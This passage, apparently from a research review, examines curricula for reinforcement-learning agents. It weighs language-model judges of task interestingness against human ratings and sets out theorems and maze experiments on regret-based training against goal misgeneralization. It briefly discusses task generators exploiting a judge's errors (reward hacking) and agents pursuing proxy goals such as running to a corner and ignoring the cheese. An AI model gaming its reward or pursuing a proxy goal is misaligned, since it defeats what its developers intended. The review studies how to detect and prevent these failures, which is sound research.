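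*CompassPlay* (2026) tries to measure usefulness more directly. It calculates how training on a proposed problem would change the solver's parameters, and compares this with the change that would improve the solver's performance on a set of reference problems. The closer the two changes are in direction, the higher the task writer's reward. The reward doesn't depend on a language model's opinion of what is worthwhile, but someone still has to choose the reference problems.

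### Scores and behaviour

*EnvHarness* (2026) modifies existing environments in which language-model agents do tasks such as repairing software. A component called EnvRigger examines records of what the agent did, which show how it succeeded or failed and not just how often. EnvRigger diagnoses flaws, changes the environment to target them, and runs the agent again to check that the change works. The system keeps the original success check, so it doesn't risk writing a faulty one, as OMNI-EPIC sometimes did. Agents trained in the modified environments did better on software and office benchmarks than agents trained in the originals.

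*From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) points out that developers already read logs of a model's attempts, guess at its weaknesses and redesign the next stage of training by hand. The paper proposes giving the redesign to a language model, and studies this in a grid world where several agents have to find their way.

| System | What the model has to answer | What it sees of the agent | Tests outside the generated tasks |
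|---|---|---|---|
| ELLM | What should the agent do now? | Its present situation | Crafter tasks with their own rewards, and tidying rooms |
| AC/DC | Is this task new? | Nothing, when judging novelty | Eight standard benchmarks |
| MAGELLAN | How likely is the agent to succeed? | Which goals it achieved | Unseen goals in the same game |
| DiCode | What should the next world contain? | Success rates | Unseen worlds in the normal game |
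| EnvHarness | What is the agent doing wrong, and how could the environment target it? | Records of its actions | Software and office benchmarks |

These tests are better evidence of ability than success on the generated tasks would be, but they weren't designed to reveal which goal an agent had learned. DiCode's test worlds, for instance, come from Craftax, the same game used for a fifth of its training. If some feature always accompanied a reward in Craftax, it would also do so in the test, so an agent that pursued the feature rather than the reward would still score highly.

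Nobody seems to have tried any of these systems on CoinRun, but the information they use suggests what would happen. An agent that only runs right would have a high success rate in training, so MAGELLAN and DiCode would move on to other tasks. EnvRigger uses records of the agent's actions, which would show the agent running past the coin if it were somewhere else. But as long as the coin is always at the end, the records would show the agent doing what its designers wanted, and EnvRigger would have no flaw to diagnose.

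## Whether a language model's sense of the interesting matches people's

OMNI and OMNI-EPIC rely on the claim by Zhang and colleagues that language models have learned human notions of interestingness from what people write. How far this claim must hold depends on how a system uses the model. If the model filters a list of tasks, as in OMNI's two game experiments, its ratings have to agree with people's. If it invents tasks, as in OMNI-EPIC, its proposals should also be about as varied as people's. If a system trains a task generator to get high ratings from the model, those ratings have to stay accurate as the generator learns to raise them. A model could meet one of these requirements and fail the others. For example, it might rate tasks as people do but keep proposing similar ones.

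### Rating mathematics problems

The most direct evidence on agreement comes from mathematics. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 online participants with some college mathematics to rate problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. Each participant rated ten of the 18 problems and had to think about each for at least a minute. The set consisted of eight problems from American school competitions, a handwritten variant of each (with larger numbers or an extra step, for example), and two controls, one of which was "What is 28 + 13?" Twelve language models rated the same problems, 20 times each.

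The researchers compared average ratings using R², which is 1 when a model's averages rise and fall in exact proportion to people's and 0 when the two are unrelated. The models scored between 0.48 and 0.78. One half of the participants compared with the other half scored 0.72, so the best models matched the group about as well as other people did. This is a strong result, but the study used only 18 problems, and one was a trivial sum that any rater could easily tell apart from the rest, which probably raised the scores.

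Models from Mistral agreed with people best, while reasoning models from DeepSeek and Qwen did poorly. Being better at solving problems didn't make these models better at judging which problems people would enjoy, though Zhang and colleagues expect OMNI to improve as language models advance.

The agreement may also arise partly because both people and models link interest to difficulty. For a typical participant, the R² between ratings of interest and difficulty was 0.47. For the reasoning models it was 0.9 or higher, and for most of the others it was above 0.8. Some of this gap may be noise, since one person's single ratings vary more than an average of 20 ratings. But if a model's ratings of interest mostly reflect difficulty, they add little to OMNI, which already measures what the agent can learn and needs the model to judge everything else.

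Models and people also differed on what makes a problem interesting. Mishra and colleagues asked 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad how much factors such as a simple and elegant statement matter to them. For every factor, the answers ranged from "not important" to "very important". Most of the models, asked 50 times each, gave only one or two different answers per factor.

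OMNI requires judging whether a task is still interesting to an agent that has mastered a similar one, which is slightly different from what this study measured. No participant saw both a problem and its variant, so the ratings can't show how quickly people tire of near-copies, or whether models would predict it.

Agreement was much weaker for problems that language models had written. Mishra and colleagues had three models write competition problems, removed the invalid ones by hand and showed some of the rest to 30 new participants, who weren't told where the problems came from. People rated them fairly well, with averages of about 60 for each of the three models. But even the best match between a model's ratings and people's was a correlation of only 0.336 (R² = 0.11), which could be due to chance. Models that had agreed well with people about human-written problems had no clear advantage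 in predicting people's ratings of these.

This part of the study was small, as the reported figures imply about two dozen problems with around 15 ratings each. Problems that were all meant to be interesting may also be hard for anyone to rank. Still, this part is closer to OMNI-EPIC's situation than the main result is. In OMNI-EPIC, GPT-4o judges tasks written by another language model, whereas OMNI's game experiments used lists written by people.

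### Whose interest

An average can hide a lot of disagreement. If half of a group rates a problem 90 and the other half rates it 10, a model that always answers 50 matches the average exactly but is 40 points away from every person's rating.

Mishra and colleagues therefore also compared the full spread of ratings for each problem, using the Wasserstein distance in rating points. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. The closest model, the small Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 were more than 21 points away. Combining the ratings of o3 and three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.07. This was the best of about 4,000 combinations, so the result could partly reflect luck, but choosing the combination on some problems and testing it on others gave almost the same distance. A curriculum could combine several judges in this way,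 although OMNI and OMNI-EPIC each use one.

People disagree about other open-ended material too. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings of quality, not interest, for each of 750 answers to requests with no single right answer. Raters often disagreed, and language models' scores tracked the average human rating less closely for the answers that raters disagreed about most. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because an average of conflicting opinions is a less reliable target.

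A curriculum that sorts tasks into interesting and boring has to ignore differences in what people find interesting. A task that a third of people would find fascinating gets the same label as one that bores everybody, and in OMNI both would lose 99.9% of their sampling weight.

It is also unclear which people a model should imitate. Mishra and colleagues suggest that a mathematics tutor should suit the pupil's level, while a system that chooses research problems may have to meet a higher standard. For a simulated robot learning to push cubes, the best guide might be an engineer, a games designer or the parent of a toddler, and they would probably choose different tasks. A language model learns from whichever of them write most, and its training text is skewed towards what writers thought readers would like. It is unknown how much this distorts a model's judgement, because the maths study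 compared models only with its own participants.

### Rivers of time

*Artificial Hivemind* is better known for finding that language models give similar answers to open-ended requests. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 such requests and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical. For 79% of the requests, answers from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, models mostly wrote that time is a river.

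For scale, Jiang and colleagues report similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that, whoever wrote them. They instead looked at pairs of answers to one request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

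Neither team knows how varied people's answers would be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might overuse it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but they suspected that language models wrote most of their online participants' answers, and they didn't use the results.

Even so, their data show heavy repetition. Of 750 metaphors for time from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared it to a river. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4% (an answer could contain several images). Metaphors for time were among the least varied of the 12 subjects they tested. They disagree with Jiang and colleagues mostly about the remaining answers, which contain many rare ideas rather than a single alternative. If the rare ideas are already there, a better prompt might bring them out.

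Schaeffer and colleagues tried five such prompts. The most effective one cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery and more than tripled one measure of how widely the embeddings spread out. Among answers clear enough to classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. But although the wording became much more diverse, the effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would be just as varied) rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance.

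This is a reason to be careful with OMNI-EPIC's evidence of diversity. Faldor and colleagues calculated cell coverage with the same embedding model that Schaeffer and colleagues used, and one of OMNI-EPIC's controls lacked the request for interesting tasks. The request might spread out the embeddings partly by changing how the model writes. Faldor and colleagues embedded the code along with the description, which should limit the effect of wording, but nobody has counted the distinct ideas in the two sets of tasks.

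### The habit of combining

In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared language models' research ideas with a human baseline of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, gave their titles and abstracts to nine language models, and asked each model for a new idea. They then used another model call to label every idea, human or model-generated, by the kind of gap it addressed and the kind of method it proposed.

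| | Human ideas | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Gap: separate lines of work need connecting | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Method: combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across seven kinds of gap (1 = all equally common) | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Evenness across seven kinds of method | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |

The models preferred to connect things. People more often explained a puzzling result, measured something new or found where a method breaks down.

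The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. The human ideas came from thousands of research teams, and one researcher who had to produce 11,683 ideas might also fall into a routine. The prompt also told the models to look for gaps across the papers, which encouraged them to propose connections between papers. But a curriculum that gets all its tasks from one model is limited to that model's range, so a comparison with many people is still informative.

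OMNI-EPIC also prompts its model for something new based on a few related examples, and its bridge with both gaps and moving segments was such a combination. Combining skills can be good practice. But if the tendency to combine is as strong in tasks as in research ideas, a long run would contain many combinations of its early tasks and fewer tasks that start from something else.

### Novel before the work, ordinary after it

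Even a model that perfectly predicted people's judgements of novelty would reproduce their mistakes, and two experiments on research ideas suggest that these mistakes can be large.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 language-processing researchers to write research ideas and to review others without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. Si, Yang and Hashimoto also found that the model's ideas lacked diversity and that language models were unreliable at evaluating ideas.

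The second experiment tested whether the ratings predicted the quality of the finished research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out a randomly assigned idea from the first experiment. Of these ideas, 19 came from experts and 24 from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper, which other researchers reviewed blind.

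| Average score out of 10 | Idea alone | Finished project |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty, human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Novelty, model ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement, human ideas | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Excitement, model ideas | 5.65 | 3.90 |

The model's advantage disappeared once the projects were finished. When each idea was counted once, scores for the model's ideas had fallen significantly further than scores for the human ones. The model's ideas ended up slightly lower, but that final difference wasn't significant. Si and colleagues also found that scores for an idea alone were mostly a weak guide to scores for the finished project. Excitement is the closest of these measures to interest, and for the model's ideas, the excitement scores at the two stages had a moderate negative correlation.

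A judge in OMNI-EPIC is in the same position as the first group of reviewers, since it sees a description and some code before any agent has trained. Training an agent is very different from writing a paper, and a task can be useful without impressing anyone. But the reviewers were experts in the field and still tended to overrate plausible ideas from a language model, so a judge that agreed with them completely would have overrated those ideas too.

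### Selecting for the judge's mistakes

Optimization makes any such mistakes more harmful. Suppose a judge's score for a task is the task's true interest plus a random error with equal variance. The R² between score and true interest is then 0.5, close to the bottom of the range in the mathematics study. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve. If a system generates 100 tasks and keeps the one with the highest score, that task will on average score about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and half of that lead will be error. It is still a better choice than a random task, but far less interesting than its score implies. Systematic errors are worse, because a generator trained against the judge can learn to exploit them, as Zhang and colleagues warn.

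Direct evidence on how well language models judge interestingness is scarce, and the nearest example concerns quality. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes a search for good and varied creative texts in which a language model scores quality. People's ratings broadly agreed with the model's. But for some search methods, the comparison suggested more frequent reward hacking, in which texts earned high scores they didn't deserve. The extent of reward hacking therefore depends on the search method as well as on how good the judge is.

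Optimization also tends to produce the kinds of material that judges did badly on in the other studies. A language model writes the candidates, and Mishra and colleagues found little agreement on model-written problems. After some selection, the candidates are also likely to be close in quality. Jiang and colleagues found that scores from language models and from reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, matched people's judgements less well when the comparison included only answers of similar quality. This needn't mean that the judges were making new kinds of mistakes, since correlations usually fall when the range of quality narrows, but judges face that narrow range late in an optimization process.

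### A growing archive and human feedback

As the task archive grows, it comes to contain discoveries that nobody has written about. Faldor and colleagues hypothesize that, with these in the prompt, a language model's judgement could generalize well outside the human data it learned from.

They leave this for future research. Chen and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, because their models kept making the same few moves even with relevant earlier papers in the prompt. But those models got no feedback from testing their ideas, whereas OMNI-EPIC shows its models records of solved and failed tasks.

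Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking people to rate tasks from the beginning and end of a long run, then checking whether the model's judgements still agreed with theirs at the end. A drop in agreement might mean either that the model's judgements had got worse or that they reflected something people had missed. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to measure how much training on each task helped an agent with other tasks.

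Under a proposal by Zhang and colleagues, people would still set the standard for what is interesting. Researchers would start with a language model that already has some sense of this, ask people to evaluate its choices, and fine-tune it on their answers as often as necessary. Zhang and colleagues call this open-endedness with human feedback, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a system's behaviour train a model that then supplies the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback suits goals that are easy to recognize but hard to define, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. Zhang and colleagues expect their method to correct poor judgements, cover skills the model knows little about and adapt the model to particular domains, but they didn't test it in the OMNI paper.

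The other studies suggest some difficulties with fine-tuning a judge on people's ratings. At 25 ratings per task, as in *Artificial Hivemind*, the 200 tasks in OMNI-EPIC's longest run would need 5,000 ratings. Some online participants might have a language model answer for them, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected in their pilot, and the judge would then learn from another model's opinions. Fine-tuning on average ratings would also favour tasks that everyone finds mildly interesting over tasks that a few people find fascinating. Reviewers' opinions changed a lot between idea and finished project, so it might be better to ask people after an agent has trained on a task, when they can see what it learned.

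## Which variation in training breaks a proxy goal

A language model could match people's judgements of interest perfectly and still pass over the levels that would correct an agent's goal, because people might find those levels dull too. Checking for this requires knowing which levels correct a proxy goal, regardless of how interesting they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues define such levels precisely and prove two theorems about when training can leave a proxy goal in place. In their experiments, standard training needed a fair number of levels in which the proxy and the intended goal call for different behaviour, while training that selected levels by regret could work with very few.

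### Levels that can separate two goals

In the earlier maze example, the mouse's cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. The intended goal, R, gives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal, P, gives the same reward for reaching the corner. Let V_R(π, θ) be the average total reward that policy π earns in level θ under R, with later rewards counting slightly less, and let V_P(π, θ) be the same quantity under P.

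A level θ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

argmax V_P(π, θ) ⊆ argmax V_R(π, θ)

Levels with the cheese in the corner meet this definition, so no amount of training in them penalizes a mouse for pursuing the corner.

A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible reward under the intended goal:

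for some π in argmax V_P(π, θ), V_R(π, θ) < max V_R(π′, θ) − C

Suppose the cheese is in the middle of the maze, ten steps from the mouse. In the experiments, a reward loses 0.1% of its value with each step of delay, so walking straight to the cheese is worth 0.999⁹, or about 0.99. A mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets no reward. The level is therefore C-distinguishing for any C up to 0.99.

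The constant C sets how much reward an agent has to lose before the loss matters. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' formal test for goal misgeneralization does not specify what counts as low reward.

Moving the cheese doesn't always produce a distinguishing level. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns zero and the mouse learns nothing about either goal. If the mouse can reach the cheese but not the corner, all policies are equally good for the proxy, including those that ignore the cheese. Such a level counts as distinguishing, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues call it "possibly" distinguishing because a mouse seeking the corner might still wander into the cheese.

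A maze level with new walls is still non-distinguishing if the cheese stays in the corner, because an agent that goes to the corner also reaches the cheese. The same was true in CoinRun, where the terrain changed but the coin stayed at the end of the level.

### When a proxy policy passes as near-optimal

Standard training only approximately maximizes average reward over a fixed distribution of levels, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it finds a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. They scale rewards so that the total for each level lies between 0 and 1. A share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, the agent meets a larger share, β, of C-distinguishing levels.

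By their first theorem, if α ≤ ε, some policy counts as near-optimal in training, but after training it is optimal for the proxy goal and loses more than βC on average under the intended goal.

The proof constructs such a policy. In every non-distinguishing level, the policy does what is best for the proxy, which by definition is also best for the intended goal, so it loses nothing. In every distinguishing level, it follows one of the proxy-optimal policies that lose more than C. It can't lose more than 1 in any level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is no more than ε. After training, it loses more than C in a share β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

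Suppose α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, and the best policy averages 0.95 in both kinds of level. A mouse that always heads for the corner averages 0.95 in 99% of the training levels and, at worst, 0 in the other 1%. Its overall average is at least 0.9405, which is at most 0.0095 below the best and within the tolerated error. If β and C are both 0.9, the same mouse loses more than 0.81 on average after training.

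With α = 0.05, this mouse would lose 0.0475 in training and no longer count as near-optimal. But a mouse that ignored the cheese in only two fifths of the distinguishing levels would lose 0.019 and still count as near-optimal. A share of distinguishing levels above ε can therefore rule out a mouse that always pursues the corner, but not necessarily one that ignores the cheese in only some of those levels.

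The theorem shows that a misgeneralizing policy can pass, but training may well find a better one. The theorem also gives no practical threshold, because ε describes how imperfect training turns out to be, which nobody knows in advance.

### Training for the worst case

A rare level has little effect on an average, however badly the agent does in it. The alternative is to train the agent to do well in whichever levels it currently handles worst, as measured by regret:

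G(π, θ) = max V_R(π′, θ) − V_R(π, θ)

The training then resembles a game between two players. The agent chooses a policy, and an adversary, which is another part of the training program, chooses the mix of levels, Λ, that gives this policy the highest average regret. The agent's objective is called minimax expected regret:

minimize over π the maximum over Λ of G(π, Λ)

The second theorem states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average reward is within ε of the best possible under any mix of the available levels.

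In their proof, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the policy can observe the whole level, so a single policy could in principle act optimally in every level. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum has a worst-case regret of at most ε. The adversary could have chosen any mix of levels the agent meets later, so the agent's average regret on that mix is also at most ε.

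This guarantee doesn't depend on α. If the cheese is out of the corner in one level in a million, that level hardly affects the average reward of a mouse that always goes to the corner. But the adversary can present that level every time, and the mouse's regret is then about 0.99.

The adversary has to maximize regret rather than minimize reward, because an adversary that minimizes reward can choose levels that nobody can solve. An unsolvable level has no regret, so an adversary that maximizes regret would avoid it. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried minimizing reward with the mouse, the cheese was unreachable in about 80% of the stored levels in most runs, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels with cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels.

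The guarantee also depends on two assumptions about the training system. The system has to be able to produce levels that would expose the proxy, although the developers don't need to know what the proxy is or which levels those are. If the system can't move the cheese out of the corner, the theorem doesn't cover mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. The reward also has to be correct in distinguishing levels. A programmer who had only ever seen cheese in the corner might write a rule that rewards reaching the corner, and an adversary using that rule would measure no regret when the mouse went to the corner and ignored the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases.

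The guarantee weakens if the agent can't observe the whole level. Suppose the mouse has time to explore only one of two corridors and can't see which one holds the cheese. No policy can be right in both versions of the level, so some regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning can then stagnate. Once the agent has reduced its worst-case regret as far as possible, the adversary keeps presenting levels where regret can't fall further, even if the agent could still improve on others. The neglected levels could include ones that separate a proxy from the intended goal. Beukman and colleagues' algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning in tests where ordinary minimax-regret training stalled. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a similar refinement, though their own mazes avoid the problem because the agent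 sees the whole level.

### How many distinguishing levels random training needs

The experiments used three kinds of maze, each on a 13-by-13 grid with walls in random places.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Non-distinguishing levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese in a random place |
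| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests |

These classifications are approximate, especially the third. The mouse needs a key for each chest, so collecting keys is sensible up to a point. A mouse that values keys for their own sake loses little when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

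Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained some agents with no distinguishing levels, some with only distinguishing levels, and others with shares from 0.001% to 10%. They then tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels. Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Lack of skill doesn't explain the failures below these thresholds, because the agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels. In distinguishing levels, they often went to the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

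In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels was enough for a large improvement. The share needed varies too much between games to give a general rule, and it depends partly on how the agent perceives the level. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the level as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of object is. The researchers marked the dish on six identical grids and the cheese on only one, to make the dish more conspicuous. When they marked the dish on only one grid, even domain randomization was fairly robust with a small share of distinguishing levels. Adding more dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to produce agents that pursued the dish.

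More conspicuous features also had more influence on the agents that Brown and Young trained to reach coloured shapes. They then built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. The model uses ten numbers to represent how much the agent values each shape and colour, and simulates how training would change them. After they fitted the model only to agents trained on one object, it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained on two objects in turn. A model like this could help predict which of the near-optimal policies training will find, a question the first theorem leaves open.

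Brown and Young also found that when the second object shared a feature with the first, agents valued the second object's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. Similarly, the mouse may be under little pressure to learn what cheese looks like as long as going to the corner earns the reward in 99% of levels. This is speculative, since Brown and Young's agents learned their objects one after another, whereas the mouse trains on a mixture of levels.

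Training for longer helped a little. When one in a thousand Cheese on a Dish levels was distinguishing, domain randomization gradually stopped producing misgeneralizing agents as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. This fits the first theorem, because longer training should reduce ε. The benefit shrank when distinguishing levels were rarer. Even after 1.5 billion steps, domain randomization was less robust than most of the regret-based methods after 200 million.

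### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared domain randomization with two existing methods that approximate the adversary. Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a store of levels, 4,096 in these experiments. The version they used alternates at random between searching and training:

1. In a search round, it draws new levels from the base distribution, runs the agent in them without training it, and estimates its regret in each one. The levels with the highest regret stay in the store.
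2. In a training round, it trains the agent on levels from the store and updates their regret estimates.

The second method, ACCEL, adds an editing step. After each training round, it makes 12 small random changes to each level it has just used, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the agent's regret in the edited levels and keeps those with high regret.

A mouse that has learned to run to the corner soon has almost no regret in ordinary mazes, so those levels drop out of the store. A maze with the cheese in the middle stays and comes up repeatedly until the mouse learns to fetch the cheese. ACCEL can also produce many versions of that maze with different walls. In the main experiments, the researchers did not let edits turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so ACCEL had to find at least one distinguishing level by chance.

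This could take a long time when the share of distinguishing levels is very small. Each training round ran 256 mazes in parallel for 128 steps. If every maze in a round is different, an agent trained for 200 million steps under domain randomization sees about 1.6 million levels. If one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, the agent sees only about 16 of them and trains on each once. ACCEL would draw about as many distinguishing levels from the base distribution, but it could store and copy them.

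The methods' success depends on how well they estimate regret, which requires knowing how much the best policy could earn. The researchers tried two estimates:

- The practical estimate takes the highest reward the agent has ever earned in the level and subtracts its current average.
- The "oracle" estimate calculates the best possible reward exactly, for example by finding the shortest path to the cheese, and subtracts the same average.

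Suppose a mouse normally ignores cheese that is ten steps away, but once reached it by accident after 30 steps. The return from that accident was 0.999²⁹, or about 0.97, so the practical estimate is close to the true regret of 0.99. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in that level, the practical estimate is zero.

In most cases, both methods selected distinguishing levels far more often than they appeared in the base distribution, and this was usually enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL with the oracle estimate was the most robust. It worked well in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels the researchers tried, including one in 100,000. PLR with the practical estimate was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall.

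The results still fell short of the theoretical guarantee. When the researchers tested individual agents on mazes that differed only in the position of the cheese, some agents still failed at certain positions. The regret-based methods also took up to twice as long to run, because they try out levels before training on them. The comparison held the number of training steps constant but not the total amount of simulation.

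### Edits that can move the cheese

If the base distribution contained no distinguishing levels, PLR could not find any, and neither could the main version of ACCEL, because its edits were restricted. In a further experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues changed what ACCEL's edits could do.

In one variant, the last edit to each maze always repositioned the cheese, placing it in the corner as often as the base distribution did. If the cheese was outside the corner in 1% of the original levels, an edited copy had a 99% chance of having it in the corner, even if the copied maze had it in the middle. This variant did worse than the main version because it could no longer reliably copy the distinguishing levels it found.

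In another variant, the last edit placed the cheese completely at random. With either estimate of regret, ACCEL then filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the base distribution had none. This shows that regret-based training can overcome a proxy goal without starting from any distinguishing levels.

This variant had no information about the proxy goal. It made random changes and kept the ones that exposed high regret. But the researchers had designed every edit to move the cheese. In a game with hundreds of adjustable features, the system might rarely change the right one, or its designers might have left that feature fixed without thinking about it.

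The position of the cheese may also have to vary over a wide enough range. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels used in training kept the cheese within a square around the corner, while the final test put it anywhere. Domain randomization did badly for every size of square the researchers tried. The regret-based methods increased the share of distinguishing levels in training and overcame the proxy in some cases.

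### When the estimate of regret is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. The base distribution contained distinguishing levels, but ACCEL didn't select them disproportionately often.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace this to the practical estimate of regret. The mouse can open at most three chests in either kind of level, because there are only three keys or only three chests. With ten chests, it will often come across some by accident, but with three it is unlikely to do well by chance, so its best reward so far may be far below what it could have earned. The estimate therefore makes regret look low in the levels where overvaluing keys loses the most reward. PLR had the same problem, but ACCEL's edits gave it more freedom to pursue the misleading estimates, and it did even worse.

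ACCEL succeeded in the same mazes when it used the oracle estimate of regret, so the failure came from poor regret estimates, not from minimizing regret. But computing the oracle estimate required comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level. That is feasible on a small grid, but in a complex environment nobody knows the best policy's return.

Researchers have continued to look for better estimates in 2026. *PACE* (2026) argues that errors in the critic's predictions of future reward distort the scores commonly used with PLR and ACCEL. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of random mazes that contain a locked door and a key. In most of them the agent can ignore both, but in a few the door blocks the only route to the goal. The paper argues that the two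 most common estimates tend to miss these difficult levels. MaxMC, which resembles the practical estimate in Keys and Chests, needs at least one good attempt. Positive value loss gives high scores when the agent does better than the critic predicted, which is unlikely in a very hard level.

Mead and colleagues instead propose a score that is high when the result of an attempt falls far below the critic's highest prediction during it. In their tests, it worked better than the existing estimates. They did not study proxy goals, but the score might help with them. In CoinRun, the critic predicted a reward near the end wall whether or not a coin was visible. If the mouse's critic similarly predicted cheese in the corner, reaching an empty corner would fall far short of that prediction, and the level would get a high score.

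However, an unsolvable level can also give a lower return than the critic predicted, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. A mouse that always ignored the cheese would never solve a level with the cheese elsewhere, so the rule would discard the level that could correct it. A single accidental success would keep the level in training, so the method might work against a weak proxy goal but fail against a strong one.

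Learnability scores, such as the p(1 − p) rule in DiCode, have a similar problem. Mitsides and colleagues chose that rule partly because earlier research had found that MaxMC and positive value loss measured learnability poorly. If a mouse reaches cheese outside the corner in 5% of attempts, the level scores 0.0475. An ordinary level that it solves 99% of the time scores only 0.0099, but one it solves half the time scores 0.25. The rule would favour half-learned levels first, and might favour levels with moved cheese once the mouse had mastered those. If the mouse never reached the moved cheese, the score would stay at zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied whether selecting levels by learnability reduces goal misgeneralization, and they thought it might help.

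Nobody seems to have published a replication of the team's experiments yet, in these mazes or in larger environments. The evidence that regret-based training can correct an agent's goal therefore comes from one team and three small games.

### Monsters, shields and trees

In these mazes, the layout determines whether a level separates two goals. Episode length mattered in the gridworld where Shah and colleagues trained an agent to gather apples among monsters. The grid starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time it collides with a monster without a shield. Shields earn no points and, as with the keys, collecting more of them eventually stops helping.

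The researchers trained separate agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps, then tested them all on episodes of 200 steps. The agents trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, but they did not ignore apples altogether. Their behaviour was between always preferring shields and preferring them only when they needed protection. A proxy goal can therefore distort an agent's priorities without completely replacing the intended goal.

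The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random. Extra training on short episodes would probably not have had the same effect as longer ones, because Shah and colleagues trained every agent for at least three billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped changing. The short episodes also gave the agents correct information about rewards, since they sometimes gained points for eating apples but never for picking up shields. These agents had too little experience of a world without monsters.

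A curriculum could have supplied that experience by starting some short episodes with no monsters. A regret-based method could have found such levels if it could change the number of monsters or the length of the episode. If it could only rearrange walls and starting positions, it might never have exposed the problem.

Sometimes the agent's own behaviour changes which situations it meets. In another gridworld, Shah and colleagues rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The agent learned continuously, without separate episodes. At first it chopped so poorly that trees were always plentiful, and chopping faster always earned more reward. "Chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" therefore favoured the same changes. The agent's growing skill then separated the two goals. It cut down nearly all the trees and earned almost nothing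 for a long time before learning to leave some standing. When the researchers changed the rules so that a fully cleared grid could never regrow, the agent still cut down every tree, and by then it was too late to learn from the mistake.

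## Whether choosing interesting tasks supplies that variation

A simple argument suggests that a curriculum of interesting tasks won't correct a proxy goal:

1. Training penalizes a proxy goal only in distinguishing levels.
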